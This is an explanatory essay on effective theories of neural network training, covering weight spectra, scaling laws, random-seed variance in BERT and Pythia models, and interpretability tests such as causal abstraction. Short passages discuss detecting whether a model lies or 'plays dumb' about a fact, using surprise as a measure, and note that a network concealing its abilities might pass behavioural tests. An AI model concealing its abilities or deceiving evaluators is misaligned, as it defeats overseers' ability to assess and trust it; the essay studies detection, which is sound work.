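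The exponent also fails the symmetry test. Suppose a layer's tail has 100 eigenvalues and an α of 3. Multiplying the incoming weights of ten ReLU neurons by 100 and dividing their outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. But if those neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and have squared lengths close to the cutoff x_min, this adds ten eigenvalues about 10,000 times as large as x_min. With the same cutoff, α drops to about 1.8. So α can indicate quality only if training reliably selects one scaling, as weight decay and gradient noise tend to do.

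In 2025, Martin and Hinrichs proposed a theoretical basis for the exponent α, the Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning (SETOL). It treats each layer as a student that learns from a teacher and calculates the layer's quality from its measured spectrum. The theory identifies α = 2 with ideal learning and adds a second condition, that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1. This condition corresponds to one step of renormalisation, in which the tail keeps the important information and the rest averages out. Martin and Hinrichs found that the two conditions approximately coincided in a three-layer network and in many large published models. But the theory takes the spectrum as an input rather than deriving it from the data and the training recipe, so it can't predict which layers will reach α = 2.

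### Laws and correlations

Of the three, scaling laws come closest to closure. For a fixed recipe and dataset, N and D determine the loss to within about 1% over a wide range, and a developer knows both before training starts. But changing the data changes the constants, and if the learning rate is badly chosen, the loss also depends on the learning rate, which the formula omits.

The learning coefficient λ obeys an exact law for an idealised learner that does Bayesian inference. Given the λ and loss of two regions, the free energy formula determines which one the learner prefers. For a transformer trained with SGD, no known equation gives the next value of λ from its present value and the loss. Hoogland and colleagues could use λ to find stages in a finished training run, but not to predict them, as a closed theory would have.

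The spectral exponent α has the weakest support as a variable in an effective theory. It correlates with test accuracy, but how strongly depends on which models are compared, and SETOL does not yet provide an equation relating the two that holds across depths and architectures. An experiment could test for such an equation by fixing the architecture and dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and checking whether networks with the same training loss and the same α in every layer also have the same test loss.

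## What averages leave out: knowledge, circuits and single networks

People who use a trained network are usually less interested in its sharpness or learning coefficient than in whether it has learned a certain fact, how it arrives at an answer, or what it will do with an unusual input. Such questions don't come up when studying a gas, and their answers can differ greatly between two networks with almost the same loss.

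### Molecules and trained neurons

Physicists can average over molecules because any molecule can take the place of any other. In ordinary air a molecule collides with others billions of times a second, so a fast one soon becomes slow and a slow one fast. A trained neuron keeps its role for as long as its weights stay fixed. The network with two hidden neurons from earlier,

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1),

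gives 8 at x = 2. If the two neurons exchange their outgoing weights but keep their incoming ones, it gives −22. The mean and variance of the weights in each layer are the same as before. Unlike a swap of whole neurons, this breaks the match that training has made between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and the averages contain no record of that match.

Collisions also erase a gas's past. Once the air in a tank has settled, measuring its pressure or temperature can't show whether it came in from the left or the right. A network, however, is useful only because it retains something of its training data. If SGD runs long enough to reach a stationary distribution, it may erase the influence of the initial weights, but the distribution still depends on the data through the loss.

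Finally, a network, unlike a gas, has a task, so its answers can be wrong. Simon and colleagues observe that functions with a meaning are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that separates dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory can therefore predict an image classifier's error rate without containing any variable for "dog".

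### A false answer about Switzerland

A reader of *Deep neural networks are not opaque* illustrated this objection by asking about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. If it states that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, can anyone tell from its weights whether it has the fact wrong or is only playing dumb? The reader did not see how effective theories would help, but allowed that this case might be solvable.

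The post's author conceded that the reader might be right, but defended part of the claim. The author argued that researchers need a mathematical definition of lying before they can detect a lie, and that a theory of networks could supply the concepts for one. The author's best attempt at a definition used surprise, which information theory measures as −log p. A system that lies about an outcome should not be surprised by the true outcome. If a model internally gives "Bern" a probability of 0.9, its surprise at the right answer is only 0.1 nats, compared with 4.6 nats at a probability of 0.01. The author expected this idea to fail in practice, because a tester would have to convince the system that the outcome had really occurred and separate surprise at the fact from surprise at the wording of the question.

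Suppose "Bern" and "Geneva" are single tokens, and someone swaps them everywhere in the training text. If they also swap the two tokens' starting weights, the new training run repeats the old one step by step with the names reversed. The loss curve, sharpness, learning coefficient and weight spectra are identical, but one network names Bern as the capital of Switzerland and the other names Geneva. These quantities therefore cannot be used to predict which city a network will name.

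### Do physics-style theories ignore the data?

Critics also make this complaint more broadly, arguing that results about wide networks and feature learning hold more or less regardless of the data, so they can't explain behaviour that appears only when a network learns from sensible data rather than random data. Defenders reply that this is true of most work on the neural tangent kernel but not of mean-field theory, which depends on the data and also applies to networks of finite size.

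The defenders are right that the equations depend on the task. In mean-field theory, the function U that determines how each neuron moves contains the target y(x) for every input, and the waves the theory predicts for modular addition come from the structure of that task. Even in the kernel theory, predicting test error requires the target.

But a better version of the critics' argument is that mean-field theory calculates what a network would do with any distribution of data, meaningful or not, without adding any understanding of the distribution itself. Researchers have to supply that understanding separately, and the theory could then extend it to networks. Simon and colleagues similarly say that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a model learns it.

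In the example of the two capitals, the full mean-field equations would give the right city for both versions of the training text, because whoever set them up had already included every right answer.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The thought experiment changed the data, but networks trained on the same data can also behave very differently, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on a new task 100 times. All 100 copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top.

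The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On 9,815 standard test pairs from the MNLI collection, the 100 copies each scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All the copies were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A network that relies on it will label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as implied by "The doctor visited the lawyer". The table gives accuracy on sentence pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and where guessing would score 50%.

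| Test | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra noun in a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Joined nouns ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Practically every copy failed on passives (the last row), so an untested ability doesn't always vary between copies. In the other four categories, the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, could determine whether a network nearly always took the shortcut or usually avoided it.

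The standard score can't distinguish these networks, because the shortcut and real knowledge of syntax agree on most ordinary sentences. If they disagreed on one pair in 200, for example, replacing the shortcut with real knowledge would raise a network's score by at most half a percentage point, less than the spread among the 100 copies. The loss would also differ little between the two strategies, so gradient descent would only weakly favor either one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training leads to one of many about equally attractive minima, and that the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which.

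Later work supports this picture. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by whether a low-loss path through weight space joined them, and got essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the shortcut test. The copies that used syntax lay in one basin of the loss, and those that used the shortcut lay in another.

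Similarly, a piece of iron below a critical temperature can be magnetised in either of two opposite directions with the same energy, so its temperature and energy don't determine the direction. Physicists complete the description by adding the magnetisation to the list of macroscopic variables. A theory of these BERT models would likewise need variables for both the strategy and the loss. It might then predict what fraction of runs ends up with each strategy, but somebody would still have to measure which strategy a particular network uses.

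### More recent experiments with random seeds

Even standard scores are stable only for some models and tasks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares two sizes of BERT, each trained 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this variation comes from the particular examples in the test set. With an unlimited supply of examples, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The training recipe therefore nearly determines the smaller model's accuracy, but not the larger model's. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found standard deviations of up to about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2) across five seeds on common language tests.

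In these studies, only the final stage of training varied. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, changed the seed for all of pretraining. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. The internal representations were also similar.

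Individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two models always give the same answer. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Two models of the same size can therefore have the same accuracy but get different questions right.

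*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. The models converged sharply early in training, diverged, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words. Names of capital cities are content words, so facts like the one about Switzerland are probably among those that depend most on the seed.

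On some tasks, the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, one cluster of runs handled the longer numbers and another mostly failed. They also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and trained it again 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the training data, one cluster of runs scored near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format, and another scored 25% or more. The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss instead of the number of right answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

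In such cases the average over an ensemble may not describe any network in it. If 40% of runs reach an accuracy of 90% and the rest reach 5%, the mean is 39%, which is far from every run. The ensemble still shows what share of runs succeed. In the addition experiments, that share mostly rose smoothly with model size, even where the most common result jumped. An effective theory could aim to predict the share, much as an insurer predicts the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

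### Directions and circuits as coarse variables

To describe one network, researchers need coarse variables that carry a meaning. The usual candidate is a feature, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to something in the input, such as the topic of a text. Its value is a weighted sum over a layer,

s = u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … + uₙaₙ,

where the aᵢ are the activations and the uᵢ are fixed coefficients. Every molecule contributes to a pressure by the same rule, whereas each neuron has its own coefficient here, and the coefficients belong to this network alone.

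The coefficients make a large difference. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons whose activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. When a text is about Switzerland, half of the activations rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1. A single neuron is a poor detector of the topic because its shift is only a tenth of its standard deviation, and the plain average over the layer doesn't shift. But if the neurons that rise get a coefficient of +1 and the others get −1, the weighted sum shifts by 100, about three times its standard deviation of 32. The topic is then easy to detect, provided that someone has found the right coefficients.

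A circuit is a set of components that pass features on to one another and combine them into new ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study features and circuits in the hope of describing the algorithms that networks have learned. According to Simon and colleagues, this work assumes that features correspond to directions, that they can be localised in particular parts of the network, that each matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. None of these assumptions has been derived from the equations of training, and the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanism.

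### Testing a coarse variable by changing it

A direction that tracks a topic may not affect the network's answer. Researchers test whether it does by changing its value inside the network and observing the output. Geiger and colleagues have proposed a framework, causal abstraction, that makes this test precise. Under this framework, a coarse description is valid if changing a variable in it always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network.

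A very small network shows how the test works. It takes three positive numbers a, b and c, where a + b is larger than c, and has two ReLU neurons with activations

h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c.

The output is 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂, which equals a + b + 2c. A researcher proposes that the network first forms the sum S = a + b and then adds 2c to it. S equals (h₁ + h₂)/2, so it can be read from the two neurons together but not from either one alone. Similarly, c equals (h₁ − h₂)/2.

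On the input (1, 2, 1) the activations are 4 and 2, and the output is 5. On the input (4, 2, 3) the value of S is 6. The researcher runs the first input again, but sets S to 6 and leaves c at 1. This changes the activations to 7 and 5, so the output is 10.5 − 2.5 = 8. The coarse description also predicts 6 + 2 = 8, so it passes.

If the researcher had guessed that the first neuron alone holds the sum, the test would have been to copy only that neuron's activation, 9, from the second run. The output would be 12.5 instead of 8, so the guess would fail. The test also rules out variables that only look important. A third neuron with activation a + b and an outgoing weight of zero would track the sum perfectly, but changing its activation would not affect the output.

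The test is closely related to closure. S is a good summary of a and b because the output depends on them only through S. Inputs such as (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), which differ in a and b but have the same S and c, must give the same output.

Researchers run the same kind of test on larger parts of real language models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied training runs published by van der Wal and colleagues. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after "1 … 9 1 … 8". Some of the smaller models never learned this, and the rest learned it at very different times, depending on the seed. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it.

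Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the skill depended on which positions the model's attention heads attend to. A head's attention map records how much each position in the text draws on every earlier one. They took the first saved copy of a model that solved the task and the copy saved just before it. They gave both the same prompt and, one head at a time, replaced the earlier copy's attention map with the later copy's. They then picked the 16 heads with the largest effect on the probability of the right answer. Replacing the maps of these heads together gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability, although its weights were unchanged. Two of the heads had clear roles. One attended to the previous token, and the other found the token to copy.

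The experiment shows that these maps were nearly all the earlier model lacked. It doesn't prove that the later model depends on them, because that would require the reverse replacement. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on this same prompt, so the result is better evidence about this prompt than about repetition in general, though they report that their findings hold with several prompts.

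A second experiment used a task with a known solution. A one-layer transformer was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model learned another output bit. In the case the researchers examined closely, two heads switched at that moment from attending everywhere to attending to the right bits. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. The attention pattern is therefore a coarse variable that, unlike the average loss alone, explains both what the model can do and why training took so long.

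### Finding coarse variables by renormalisation

In both experiments, the researchers had to guess the right variables before they could test them. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to find the right variables systematically, with methods modelled on renormalisation. They don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in physicists' strict sense.

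They start from the claim that existing tools can describe a network at different levels of detail but give no principle for choosing the level. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. If the list is made longer, a direction that responds to scientists in general may split into separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The proper unit, "scientist" or "Einstein", depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

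In the method that Greenspan and colleagues have in mind, the researcher would supply a set of candidate features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a behaviour to preserve, and a tolerance for error. The method would keep the features that affect this behaviour at the chosen resolution and rank them by importance. It would discard finer features and directions along which the activations hardly vary. It would also guarantee that no change confined to the discarded part could alter the behaviour by more than the tolerance.

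The bound is the most ambitious part, and it differs from the average-case predictions that Simon and colleagues prefer. An average gives little information about rare inputs, and dangerous behaviour might occur on only a few of them. If such a bound held, the details that the description leaves out could not include harmful behaviour.

A direction with low variance can still strongly affect the output, so low variance alone is not a safe reason to discard it. Suppose the activations vary independently along two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along one and 0.01 along the other, and the output adds the first value to 200 times the second. Dropping the second direction keeps 99.99% of the variance in the activations but removes 80% of the variance in the output. Greenspan and colleagues list mistakes of this kind among the ways their programme could fail. A method might also use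 the wrong scale or stop at the wrong resolution. In physics, "dangerously irrelevant" quantities shrink at every step of renormalisation but still affect the large-scale result. Super weights suggest that language models, too, may contain small details with large effects.

Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model in which the right scales are known in advance and for a general tool to use on real networks, but leave both to future work. Their clearest existing example of a known scale comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. The network determines the overall composition while the noise is strong and adds edges and textures as the noise fades, so the noise level acts as a scale. The designers of diffusion models built that scale in, but nobody knows which scale to use for language models. Candidates include the length of the context and the eigenvalues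 of a kernel.

Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024) carried out a full calculation for very wide networks in *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*. They ranked combinations of weights by the Fisher information, the same measure that separates stiff directions from sloppy ones, and set those below a cutoff to zero or redrew them from their initial distribution. Raising the cutoff step by step approximately reverses training, because it removes what the network learned, starting with the finest distinctions. They derived formulas for this process at infinite width and confirmed them on an ensemble of trained, very wide ReLU networks. This shows that a consistent procedure exists in the simplest case, but the result concerns the distribution of outputs over an ensemble and doesn't identify a feature or a circuit in any single network.

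### Physics, biology and psychology

In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued for explaining AI systems at a high level rather than starting with the mechanisms inside them. The study of BERT gives this view some support, because McCoy and colleagues found the difference between their networks from behaviour alone. They succeeded, though, because they already suspected a particular shortcut and had a test for it. A behavioural test can only reveal differences that someone has thought to look for, and a network that conceals its abilities might pass it.

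Simon and colleagues answer a similar objection, that only a model's high-level behaviour matters and that microscopic theories are too close to the details to capture it. They agree that such behaviour is important and propose a division of labour. Learning mechanics, the physics of networks, would explain training through quantities such as loss and sharpness. Mechanistic interpretability, the biology, would describe features and circuits. A psychology of networks would study their capabilities, personality and goals. Simon and colleagues expect people to need all three, and they place interpretability between the other two. On this view, the question about Geneva is reasonable, but it belongs to a discipline other than learning mechanics.

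The proposal depends on whether the levels can be connected. Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement. They hope that a theory of training can establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, for example when features are directions, and explain why particular circuits form. They compare this to the way evolution explains how organs came to be as they are. Interpretability also gives theorists specific things to explain. For example, its researchers discovered the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, and several theoretical papers have since tried to explain how training produces them.

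The experiments of Baherwani and colleagues come close to such a connection by linking a skill to the attention patterns behind it and to the point in training when those patterns appear. But no equation yet predicts from the data, the architecture and the seed whether or when a given model will learn the patterns.
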